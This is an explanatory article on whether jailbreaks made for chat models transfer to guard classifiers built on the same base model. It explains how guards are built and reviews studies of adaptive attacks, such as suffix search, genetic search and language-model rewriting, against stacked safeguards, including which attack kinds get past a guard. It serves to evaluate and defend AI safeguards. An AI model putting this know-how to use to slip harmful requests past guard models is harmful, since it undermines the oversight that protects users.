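# Transfer of jailbreaks from language models to guard models built on the same base

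## Guard models, shared base models and the question of transfer

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. Developers place it around the policy model, the language model that answers the user. (The name "policy model" comes from reinforcement learning, not from the written content policies that many guards apply.) Most current guards are language models themselves, and developers usually make them by adapting an existing model to classification, often a close relative of the chat model that the guard will protect. This saves a lot of computation, but the guard and the policy model may then have started from the same weights, and an attack on one might work on the other. Transfer means that an attack made for one model succeeds on another.

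### One request, two models

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email that impersonates a bank to steal customers' passwords. An input guard reads the request first. If it returns "unsafe", the system blocks the request before it reaches the policy model. Otherwise the policy model either refuses or writes the email. An output guard then reads the response, and the system shows or withholds it accordingly.

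The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, a guard with 12 billion parameters, compares input filtering with output filtering, which an operator can combine. Input filtering catches a bad request before the policy model responds. Output filtering gives the policy model a chance to handle the request harmlessly, so the system censors only unsafe answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more.

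A guard may also read the prompt and the response together. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) calls this a transcript classifier, and also gives a rule for systems with separate input and output guards. The input guard gives the prompt q a score a(q) between 0 and 1, the output guard gives the policy model's response r a score b(r), and the operator sets thresholds s and t. The user receives r only if a(q) < s and b(r) < t.

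A guard's position affects transfer because it determines which text the guard reads. An input guard or a transcript classifier reads the prompt, which the attacker writes, while a guard that reads only the response sees text that the attacker influences indirectly. McKenzie and colleagues withheld the prompt from their output guards because wording that got past the input guard might otherwise have got past the output guard too.

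Guards also miss harmful text when nobody is attacking them. On Meta's in-house English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe responses, so its miss rate (the share of harmful inputs that a guard labels safe) was 31%. Across seven other languages, the miss rate was 57%. The English figure averages all harm categories equally, including defamation and election misinformation, where a correct label can depend on facts the guard does not have, so it is a poor guide to the miss rate for any one kind of harm. Still, in some attacks that appear to transfer, the guard would have missed the plain request anyway.

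### Pretraining, fine-tuning and degrees of kinship

A developer first builds a base model by pretraining it on a very large body of text, usually to predict the next piece of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Examples for a policy model train it to answer helpfully and refuse some requests, while those for a guard pair prompts and responses with safety labels. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, used 1.19 million such labeled examples for its Qwen3Guard series.

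Fine-tuned guards often still work by generating text. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* is a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe", with a list of violated categories if the content is unsafe. The probability of the first token serves as the score. The template in Google's *ShieldGemma model card* casts the model as a policy expert, then gives the user's prompt, optionally the chatbot's response, a safety guideline and a closing question, which the guard answers "Yes" or "No". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's written policy along with the content and reasons its way to a decision, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. So a guard and a policy model read the same request inside different surrounding text, even when they are built on the same base model.

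How much of the base model remains after fine-tuning is an open question. Meta acknowledges on the Llama Guard 3 and 4 model cards that limits in the pretraining data might restrict the guard's common-sense judgements, languages and policy coverage, and that adversarial attacks might bypass it. Neither point establishes that an attack on a Llama chat model will also work on Llama Guard.

Guard models vary in how closely they are related to the models they guard. The relation is closest when the policy model and the guard share the same weights, so that the operator prompts the policy model a second time to ask whether the answer it just gave is harmful. McKenzie and colleagues tested a similar setup in which a smaller Qwen3 model guarded Qwen3-14B, with a few examples in the smaller model's prompt and no fine-tuning.

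Two fine-tunes of the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) are one step further apart. Llama Guard 3 8B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model both descend from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Meta recommends deploying the guard with Llama 3.1, so this is an ordinary pairing. Some guards branch off later, after chat training. NVIDIA made *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* by tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version, with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) likewise describes the company's two guards as fine-tunes of their gpt-oss counterparts, the open-weight models it recommends for direct use by end users. A guard that branches off after chat training starts with the chat model's refusal training as well as its pretraining. Because OpenAI had added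 no biological or cybersecurity data, it applied its earlier worst-case estimates for gpt-oss to the guards as well. That argument concerns dangerous knowledge, not susceptibility to jailbreaks, but it indicates how much a developer may expect fine-tuning to leave in place.

A guard's base can also belong to the same family as the model it protects but differ in size or generation. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* is built on Llama-3.2-1B, so when it guards an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, its base is smaller and from a later release. The name "Llama Guard 3" therefore covers more than one base. Google built its first ShieldGemma models on Gemma 2, but trained the image classifier described in its *ShieldGemma 2 model card* from the instruction-tuned 4B checkpoint of Gemma 3.

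It is harder to say whether Llama Guard 4 shares a base with the models it guards. Meta started from the pretrained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout has one shared expert, a block of weights that every token passes through, and sixteen other experts among which a router chooses. Meta removed the sixteen experts and the router, kept the shared expert, and trained the remaining model as a classifier without further pretraining. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents the guard as designed for both Scout and the related Llama 4 Maverick, and the guard uses the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, as both models. The guard is a fine-tune of the same pretrained checkpoint as Scout, with most of the experts removed, but it is only a relative of Maverick, which is a different size.

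The most distant case is a cross-family guard, whose base a different developer pretrained separately from the policy model's. A same-family guard derives from the policy model's own base or a close relative of it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) paired Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT with four guards from other developers. One was WildGuard, which the American non-profit research institute Ai2 fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.3, a model by the French company Mistral AI. The weights of a cross-family guard and its policy model are unrelated, but their training data may overlap, because separate developers may pretrain on much of the same public text. A guard can also be trained on a policy model's outputs. For example, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on answers that Llama 2 and Llama 3 had generated.

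| Guard | Developer | Starting model | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta | Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | Prompts and responses |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Meta | Llama-3.2-1B, pretrained | Prompts and responses |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | Llama 4 Scout, pretrained, then pruned | Prompts and responses, with images |
| ShieldGemma 1 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Google | Gemma 2 | Prompts, alone or with responses |
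| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | Google | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | Images |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | Qwen | Qwen3-4B | Prompts, alone or with responses |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20b, 120b) | OpenAI | gpt-oss model of the same size | Text, under a policy the developer supplies |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Prompts and responses |

A guard's name is poor evidence of its base. WildGuard is built on Mistral, which its name doesn't indicate, and Llama Prompt Guard 2 isn't built on a Llama model. According to the card for *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta built that model on mDeBERTa and the 22-million-parameter version on DeBERTa-xsmall, both small open-source models from Microsoft. The licence attached to the card also requires anyone who uses Llama materials or their outputs to train or improve a model, and then distributes that model, to begin its name with "Llama". A model with a different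 base could therefore carry the name because its developer trained it on text that a Llama model generated.

### Strings and rewordings

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a policy model give an answer its developers trained it not to give. McKenzie and colleagues treat it as an altered version of a harmful query and grade the answer against the original. If a softened version of the bank-email request yields only general advice on customer email, the attack has failed, even though the model answered. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

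Some jailbreaks are strings that mean nothing to a reader. One example is an adversarial suffix, a string found by automatic search that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model comply. A suffix is universal if it works on many different requests. Other jailbreaks are readable rewordings of a request, such as those that use persuasion or leave the aim implied. Software can produce these too, so the two kinds differ in readability rather than automation.

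Suffixes found by search and rewordings give different reasons to expect transfer. A search keeps any suffix that changes the tested model's output, even a meaningless one, so the suffix may exploit a quirk of that model's weights. If it does, a model with similar weights and the same tokenizer is the most likely to share the quirk. A rewording works through what its words convey, so any model that has learned to associate harm with blunt language might misjudge a gentler version of the same request, regardless of who pretrained it. Experiments may not bear out this reasoning about mechanisms, but it is enough to show that a result about suffixes cannot substitute for one about rewordings.

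### Compliance and the "safe" label

An attack on a policy model aims to make it comply with a request, while an attack on a guard aims to make it output the label "safe". A response can be labelled safe without complying, as an example on Qwen's model card for Qwen3Guard shows. The guard labels a request for help in making a bomb unsafe. When a chatbot's refusal is added, the guard labels the response safe and reports separately that it is a refusal. Both labels are correct, because one applies to the request and the other to the response. Ai2 built this distinction into WildGuard's instructions, which tell the model to judge whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. Meta designed Llama Prompt Guard 2 for a different purpose, to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

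Wording that helps a jailbreak work on the policy model can make the guard more likely to flag it. Qwen3Guard has a category for inputs that explicitly try to override the system prompt, so it can flag a jailbreak for such language as well as for any harmful request.

Karne's measurements show that a harmful request can get past a policy model but not a guard, or the reverse, and that how often this happens varies greatly between guards. He set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a pool of benign prompts, then tried 647 harmful requests in indirect wording. Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of them at least once in eight attempts. Of those 340, WildGuard flagged 47% and Llama Guard 3 flagged only 4%. Gemma refused the other 307 every time, but WildGuard missed 37% of them and Llama Guard 3 missed 74%. Neither guard shares a base with Gemma, so these figures don't show how a shared base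 affects transfer.

The operator's main concern is co-failure, in which the policy model complies with an input that the guard fails to flag. The operator cannot work out how often this happens from the two models' separate failure rates. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the defences in place, will deliberately look for such inputs.

There are three competing views on how a shared base affects that risk. The first is that a guard inherits its base model's weaknesses, so an attack that works on the policy model will tend to work on a guard from the same family. The second is that attacks transfer unreliably even within a family, because fine-tuning, a different template and a different target change what the attack has to achieve. The third is that guards and policy models share failures regardless of family, because they have learned to recognise harm by similar cues.

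## How to measure whether a guard fails together with its policy model

If guards inherit their base's weaknesses, a guard should miss an unusually large share of the harmful inputs that its policy model answers, and an even larger share when the two models have the same base. To check this, an evaluator has to run both models on the same inputs and estimate how much their failures would overlap if the base played no part, since two models can both fail on a request simply because it is difficult.

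### From two failure rates to a joint one

Let p1 be the share of harmful inputs on which the policy model complies, and p2 the guard's miss rate on the same inputs. If the failures are independent, both models fail on a share p1·p2. Otherwise the joint rate also depends on ρ, the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 under independence:

joint failure rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

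The identity follows from the definition of a correlation. If each failure is scored 1 and each success 0, the average product of the two scores is the joint failure rate, and subtracting p1·p2 gives the covariance. A score that is 1 with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), and ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives the identity, which holds exactly for any set of inputs.

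Suppose the policy model complies on 30% of inputs, the guard misses 20%, and ρ is 0.4. Independence would give a joint failure rate of 6%. The square root comes to 0.183, so the correlation adds 0.4 × 0.183, or 7.3 percentage points, and the joint rate is about 13.3%. For 1,000 inputs the counts are:

| | Guard flags | Guard misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model complies | 167 | 133 | 300 |
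| Policy model refuses | 633 | 67 | 700 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The guard misses 133 of the 300 inputs that the policy model answers, or 44%, and just under 10% of the inputs that it refuses. The guard's overall miss rate of 20% combines both groups, so it is less than half the rate on answered inputs, where failures reach a user. Karne's percentages for Gemma imply a ρ of roughly 0.3 with Llama Guard 3 and 0.16 with WildGuard, so a value of 0.4 is high but plausible.

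Some developers already report a guard's catch rate on the policy model's failures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the effect of Llama Guard 3 as a percentage change in Llama 3's violation rate. A 50% reduction means that the guard stopped half of the violations that would otherwise have occurred.

The correlation is harder to interpret when one model fails much more often than the other, because it can reach 1 only if p1 and p2 are equal. If p is the smaller rate and P the larger, the maximum correlation is √(p(1 − P)/(P(1 − p))). In the example the maximum is 0.76, which would occur if the policy model answered all 200 inputs that the guard misses. For a guard that misses 3% of inputs and a policy model that complies on 74%, the maximum is only about 0.10. The correlation can therefore be close to zero even when every guard miss lets a harmful answer through.

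Software engineers have dealt with the same problem in N-version programming, where several teams write versions of one program and the system takes a majority vote. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as versions are added, provided that the versions fail rarely and independently. Knight and Leveson measured how that assumption breaks down, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes. In their experiment, simultaneous failures exceeded the number expected under independence, and a few kinds of fault accounted for most of them. Programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way, which is similar to the worry about models with the same pretraining. Hatton also found that versions did not fail independently, but later showed that multi-version systems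 can still bring useful gains.

The analogy is limited. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that reliability models for redundant components assume a fixed distribution of demands. But an attacker on a language model chooses the demands.

### Behaviours, inputs and assembled systems

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that an evaluator might report as "failing together". The first is behaviour-level overlap, where a behaviour is a harmful request from a benchmark, such as the bank email that steals passwords. The evaluator attacks each defence with its own search and counts the behaviours on which both searches succeed, whether or not they used the same prompts. The second is shared-input overlap, for which the evaluator gives the same prompt to both defences and records whether both fail. The joint-failure identity describes a deployed system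 only when p1, p2 and ρ come from shared inputs. The third is assembled-system success, the share of behaviours on which an attacker who targets the whole system gets a harmful answer.

The two measurements can disagree, as with the bank email. Suppose one wording gets the policy model to write the email but the guard flags it, while another gets past the guard but the policy model refuses it. Both defences have then failed at the behaviour level, although they never fail on the same input. An attacker on the assembled system needs a single wording that gets past both, and neither measurement shows whether one exists or how long it would take to find. A test on a fixed set of prompts can also find no shared failures even when a search against the whole system would find many.

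A transfer rate is measured by running both models on the same inputs. The evaluator takes prompts that worked on the policy model, gives them to the guard, and reports the share that the guard labels safe. This share is the joint failure rate divided by p1, or 44% in the worked example. From guard to policy model, the same 1,000 inputs give 133 out of 200, or 67%. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore report quite different transfer rates from the same results if they measured transfer in opposite directions.

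A transfer rate also needs to be compared with the guard's miss rate on inputs that the policy model refuses. The 44% transfer rate indicates overlap only because that miss rate is far lower. A guard that missed 44% of all harmful requests would produce the same transfer rate with no correlation. A transfer rate does not estimate how often attacks would succeed against the policy model and guard together, because the search that produced the prompts did not account for the guard.

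### Seven safeguards around Vicuna and Llama 2

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. Their main target was Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an open-weight chat model with weak refusal training. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. They ran each search three times with different random seeds, so most of their attack success rates are based on 300 attempts.

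They tested seven safeguards:

- A likelihood filter blocks prompts that contain a stretch of improbable text.
- A token-anomaly statistic looks for unusual surface patterns in the prompt.
- Two probes, small linear classifiers, read the policy model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.
- A refusal-priming prompt changes the system context so that the policy model is more inclined to refuse.
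- A perturbation aggregator makes several altered copies of the prompt, obtains a response to each, and returns one from the majority, whether that majority refused or complied.
- A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both the prompt and the response.

The main attack automatically searched for readable prompts. It could return only a prompt that the safeguard had let through, so it was an adaptive attack on each defence. An automated grader that took no part in the search then decided whether the answer was harmful.

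The results tables give only the guard's size. In an earlier, single-seed run of the same seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed used Llama Guard 3 8B, whose base is Llama-3.1-8B. The false-refusal rate with the guard in place was 26% in both runs, so the guard was very probably the same model. Of the two targets, Llama-2-7b-chat comes from Llama 2, and so does version 1.5 of Vicuna, although Alotaibi and Ahmed do not give Vicuna's base. The guard and both targets therefore belong to one developer's line of models, but the guard's weights come from a later, separate pretraining run. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test a guard built on the targets' own base or one from another developer.

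### Repeated runs and request difficulty

Two searches can break the same behaviours even when no defence connects them. To measure this overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the main attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared the lists of broken behaviours using φ, the name for ρ when both outcomes are yes-or-no. The three pairs of runs had φ values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. A pair of safeguards has to exceed this baseline before anyone can attribute its overlap to the pairing.

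Among the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, while the three baseline estimates spanned 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment cannot distinguish any of these pairs from the same attack run twice, so the high correlations are not strong evidence of common blind spots. The experiment also does not show that the safeguards fail independently, since all these correlations are far above zero.

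Much of the overlap came from differences in how difficult the requests were. Some behaviours were easy to elicit from Vicuna and others hard. In the fitted statistical model, the behaviour under attack accounted for 69% of the variance in success. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant each behaviour's success rate against the undefended model, the mean φ for the non-guard pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also used the fitted model to estimate what φ would be if the safeguards had nothing in common except the difficulty of the requests, and got 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

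If ambiguous requests confuse both a guard and its policy model, their failures will correlate even if the two have different bases. A joint failure does an operator the same harm whether a difficult request or an inherited flaw caused it. But only the overlap that remains after accounting for difficulty is evidence that the guard inherited weaknesses from its base, and even that overlap may have other causes.

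The two probes show how an apparent family effect can shrink when it is measured again. They read the same network at different depths and learned from the same examples, so Alotaibi and Ahmed expected them to fail together more than any other pair. In the earlier single-seed run, their φ was 0.75, and their association remained after a strict control for difficulty. When the grader judged every response five times and the majority decided, the odds ratio for that association fell from 159 to 11.8, and two pairs with no common mechanism passed the same test. In the three-seed run, the probes still had the highest φ, 0.646, but this was only 0.026 above the baseline. The early-layer probe also separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful from benign requests, so part of what it had learned was topic.

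On Llama-2-7b-chat, the baseline was too unstable to use. The undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 behaviours in 100, and the three baseline estimates were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. With only two runs, the baseline would have been 0.504 and every pair would have been below it, which would have appeared to confirm the Vicuna result, but the third run removed that support. Controlling for difficulty removed 34% of the association on this target, compared with 71% on Vicuna, so the share varies between targets.

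### The guard under different attacks

The guard's advantage over the other safeguards depended on the kind of attack. The table shows attack success on Vicuna with each safeguard. The second column covers attacks in which a language model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's replies. The suffix column covers attacks that add the same string to every request, and the last column covers unaltered requests.

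| Safeguard in place | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model | Universal suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Early-layer probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Mid-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
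| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the genetic search, the guard cut attack success from 0.74 to 0.03, far lower than with any other safeguard. The suffix result is more relevant to transfer. Adding the suffix raised attack success on Vicuna from 0.07 to 0.32, but the guard blocked 98% of the requests both with and without it. The test covered only one suffix and one guard, and the guard came from a later Llama generation than Vicuna, so the result does not rule out suffix transfer between two fine-tunes of the same checkpoint.

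With the guard in place, rewriting by a language model succeeded on 0.19 of attempts, a higher rate than the genetic search achieved, even though it tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour compared with 720 for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to how each attack changes the prompt. The genetic search puts framing sentences around a request, and the guard classifies the result as a jailbreak attempt. The language model changes the request itself until the guard classifies it as benign.

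They add that 81% of the rewriting attempts still failed against the guard. With no safeguard, 78% failed. The attack succeeded 58 times in 300 with the guard and 67 times without it. The searches ran separately, so these are not the same prompts, but the guard made little difference to the final outcome of this attack.

The guard's strong results also came with more unanswered benign requests, 26% of those in the benchmark compared with 8% for Vicuna alone. Karne's much lower catch rate for Llama Guard 3 was measured on indirectly worded requests, at a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms. Neither setting shows how strong the guard is in general.

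### The same prompts, given to every safeguard

To measure shared-input overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from eight genetic searches, one against each safeguard and one against Vicuna alone, and ran every prompt through every safeguard and through the undefended model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1.000, the value for perfect co-failure, only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both returned Vicuna's own answer every time. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts and the mid-layer probe blocked 30.

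Prompts found by a search against one safeguard worked almost equally well against most of the others. Excluding the guard, success averaged 0.717 on the targeted safeguard and 0.695 on the others. Most of these safeguards had no effect, so an attack had little to adapt to, and the similar rates are not evidence of strong transfer. Running the undefended model on the same prompts reveals this, which is why Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend it for any such comparison.

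A high block rate can mislead in the opposite way, because it counts prompts that would have failed anyway. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the mid-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it, and its outcomes had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but many of them would have succeeded, and its correlation with the undefended model was 0.520. A guard's block rate on jailbreak prompts is misleading in the same way unless the evaluator also records which prompts the policy model would have answered.

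The published counts for Vicuna and the guard are enough to estimate ρ, the correlation in the joint-failure identity. Vicuna gave a harmful answer to 588 of the 800 prompts. The guard let 14 prompts through, and 11 of those produced harmful answers. Its miss rate was therefore 1.9% on the prompts that Vicuna answered harmfully and 1.4% on the other 212, which gives a ρ of about 0.015. Under this attack, the guard's misses were close to independent of Vicuna's failures. The estimate rests on 14 misses in one replicate of an attack that the guard handles well. There are no comparable counts for the rewriting attack, where the guard missed enough prompts for their overlap with Vicuna's failures to matter.

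The behaviour-level figures for the guard are even less informative. Its φ with the other safeguards ranged from 0.014 to 0.110. The highest value, 0.110, was with the likelihood filter, and it is about the maximum possible when the guard fails on 3% of attempts and the filter on 72%. Every behaviour that broke the guard also broke the filter, but with only around three such behaviours per run, that could easily be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that correlations are informative for weak defences but much less so for strong ones, because a strong defence produces too few failures to compare.

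### Attacks on the assembled stack

An operator who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate how often the combination fails by counting the behaviours on which every safeguard failed. With all seven safeguards on Vicuna, this estimate was 0.017, while a direct attack on the combination succeeded on 0.023 of attempts. The guard alone had allowed 0.030. These three figures are too close to zero to tell apart, so Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard and repeated the test.

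Based on their separate results, the remaining six safeguards together should have had an attack success rate of 0.473, but a direct attack on them reached 0.573. In each of four pairs of safeguards, the direct attack's success rate exceeded the estimate by 0.067 to 0.087, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack success rate against the six-part stack was 0.063, compared with an estimate of 0.013, while the full stack with the guard blocked all 300 attempts. The paper describes that last result as a failure to find an attack within the search budget, which is the right way to describe any zero from a search.

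In the study's earlier single-seed run, the estimate built from separate tests had erred in the opposite direction. The estimate for the six safeguards was 0.19, but the direct attack succeeded on no behaviours because the search never found a prompt that passed all six. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic had stricter thresholds in that run, while the two probes had laxer ones. In the later run, each search against the defended model also started from prompts that already worked against the bare model. These differences may explain the reversal, but no experiment tested them separately.

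Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how often the stack would refuse benign requests. For 60% of the benchmark's benign requests, at least one of the seven safeguards refused when tested alone, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt or the system context, so they affect what the next one receives.

### Grading noise and the missing comparison

The labels behind these figures are imperfect. When the grader judged the same prompt and response twice, it changed its verdict on harm in 4.7% of cases. One author labelled 618 mostly difficult responses without seeing the grader's verdict and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Attack success may therefore be somewhat higher than reported. With the human labels, the baseline moved from 0.620 to 0.594 and no non-guard pair exceeded it, so the main comparison did not depend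 on the grader.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* covers only single-turn jailbreaks, two 7-billion-parameter targets, one set of 100 behaviours and two kinds of adaptive search. The shared-input results come from a single replicate. Only one of the seven safeguards was a language model acting as a judge, so most of the pairs provide little evidence about how two language models fail together.

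Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the overlap to arise because every safeguard surrounds the same policy model. They conclude that their measurements neither require that explanation nor refute it, and that a proper test would change the shared model while keeping the defences the same. Their hypothesis concerns the policy model that the safeguards protect, not the base model that a guard was built on.

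To test the effect of the guard's base, an evaluator would keep the same targets and change the guard. The original guard in *Llama Guard* (2023) is a fine-tune of Llama2-7b, and *ExpGuard* (2026) lists two Aegis-Guard models that NVIDIA's researchers derived from that guard with LoRA. All three are built on Llama 2, as are both targets. WildGuard, built on Mistral, could be the cross-family comparison. Because these guards also differ in training data and accuracy, the evaluator would have to set them to the same false-alarm rate, run them on the same prompts, and compare their misses on requests of similar difficulty.

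## The case that a guard inherits the weaknesses of its base model

As a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer. These are its activations, or hidden states, and the model's output depends on them. Together they form its internal representation of the text. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has such representations, so a guard and a policy model with a common base may represent a prompt in much the same way. Set out in full, the argument from this fact to shared weaknesses has four premises:

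1. Fine-tuning preserves much of the base model's internal representation.
2. A policy model and a guard with the same base therefore share many features, the properties of a text that their activations encode.
3. Jailbreaks work by changing those features.
4. The guard's verdict depends on the features that the jailbreak changes.

If all four premises hold, a prompt that makes the policy model comply should also tend to make the guard output "safe". The last premise is necessary because a guard could share nearly all its features with the policy model and still base its verdict on features that the jailbreak does not affect.

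### From a released model to its fine-tunes

If fine-tuning preserves a model's weaknesses, a jailbreak made on a released model should still work after another developer fine-tunes that model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away* on eight open-weight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They made five variants of each source model by fine-tuning it separately on two general-instruction datasets, two coding datasets and one mathematics dataset. They then used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used automatic search, to find adversarial suffixes on the source models, and tried the resulting prompts on the variants. Each group of variants was most vulnerable to prompts made on its own source model.

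The table gives success rates in percent for 100 harmful requests, averaged over the five variants of each source. The columns differ in where the search ran.

| Source of the variants | On the variant itself | On its source | On Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 47.4 | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 29.6 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
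| DeepSeek-7b-chat | 43.8 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-7b-chat | 48.4 | 17.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.0 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 65.0 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 70.2 | 39.6 | 21.8 |

Prompts found by searching on the source model succeeded 32% to 56% as often as prompts found by searching on the variant itself. Much of the weakness therefore survived fine-tuning, though an attacker without access to the variant still succeeded much less often. Readable prompts found with a genetic search also transferred, with 39% to 79% of the success rate of the same search on the variant.

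The last column shows that the advantage came from sharing a checkpoint rather than from belonging to the Llama family. Seven of the eight groups descend from neither Llama-2-7b-chat nor Vicuna-7b, and in six of those seven, prompts from the group's own source did better than suffixes found on those two models. DeepSeek was the exception, by a small margin. The same suffixes succeeded on 40.2% of attempts against variants of Llama-2-7b-chat but on 0.6% against variants of Llama-2-13b-chat, although the two Llama 2 models use the same tokenizer. This supports the inheritance view for guards that share a checkpoint with their policy model, but gives it much less support where the two differ in size or generation.

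Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusal training, which would let old jailbreaks through for a different reason. Tan and colleagues tested this by sending plain harmful requests to the variants. The variants refused nearly all of them, and those of the two Llama 2 models refused every one, so weakened refusal training does not explain the transfer.

The table reports joint rates, which divide by all prompts, including those that failed on the source, so it understates how often a working jailbreak transferred to a variant. Counts in the first version of the paper allow estimates of this transfer rate for some models. On Llama-2-7b-chat, 88 of 250 prompts worked, and between 68 and 78 also worked on each variant, a transfer rate of 77% to 89%. The rate was 40% to 80% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 39% to 79% for Gemma-7b-it. These counts are only approximate. For two DeepSeek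 variants, the paper lists more transferable prompts (114 and 109) than the source had successful ones (107), which is impossible under the paper's own definition.

The fine-tuning in this experiment was light, with one pass over datasets of 8,000 to 80,000 examples. Within that range, the amount of data made little difference on Llama-2-7b-chat, where 77 prompts transferred to the variant trained on the smallest dataset and 78 to the variant trained on the largest. Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled examples, about fifteen times the largest of these datasets. Those examples also include harmful text, for which the guard has to learn a new output. This training may change the relevant features more than fine-tuning on coding exercises does.

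The models in Tan and colleagues' experiment are also related differently from some real pairs of guard and chat model. All eight source models, which Tan and colleagues call "pretrained", had already been through chat and safety training. The experiment therefore resembles the case of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, which was built from a chat-trained model. Llama Guard 3 8B was not built from the chat model it protects, so a jailbreak may exploit something that chat training introduced and the guard never had.

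### What the source's hidden states reveal

Tan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the source model's hidden states to test whether the model already encodes the difference between prompts that transfer and prompts that do not. A linear classifier only compares a weighted sum of the hidden state's values with a threshold, so if it can separate the two kinds of prompt, the hidden states encode the difference in a simple form.

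In the first version of the paper, classifiers on the last layer of Llama-2-7b-chat were right 84% to 92% of the time, depending on the variant. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they were right 68% to 72% of the time. The revised version uses a harder test, in which the classifier is trained on the results from four variants and predicts the results on the fifth. Accuracy on Llama-2-7b-chat was then about 75% from roughly the fifteenth layer onward, even when the fifth variant was trained on mathematics. Tan and colleagues suggest that safety training acts along certain directions in the activations, that harmless fine-tuning preserves them, and that a transferable prompt moves the activations outside those directions.

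The way the prompts were labelled weakens this result. A prompt counts as transferable only if it works on both the source and the variant, so the non-transferable class includes every prompt that failed on the source. For the Llama-2-7b-chat variant trained on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, that class had 175 prompts in the first version, of which 162 had never worked on the source and only 13 had worked there but failed on the variant. A classifier could therefore score well just by recognising prompts that jailbreak the source, without learning which of them still work after fine-tuning. The experiment is better evidence that hidden states reflect whether a jailbreak works than that they reveal whether a variant will inherit it.

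Tan and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7b-chat with its variants layer by layer. Earlier work on image models had found that fine-tuning barely changes some layers, which attacks can target. Tan and colleagues could not identify any layers in the language models that had clearly changed less than the others. Their transfer results are consistent with the premise that fine-tuning preserves much of the representation, but what it preserves is not confined to a set of unchanged layers.

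### Similar representations and transfer

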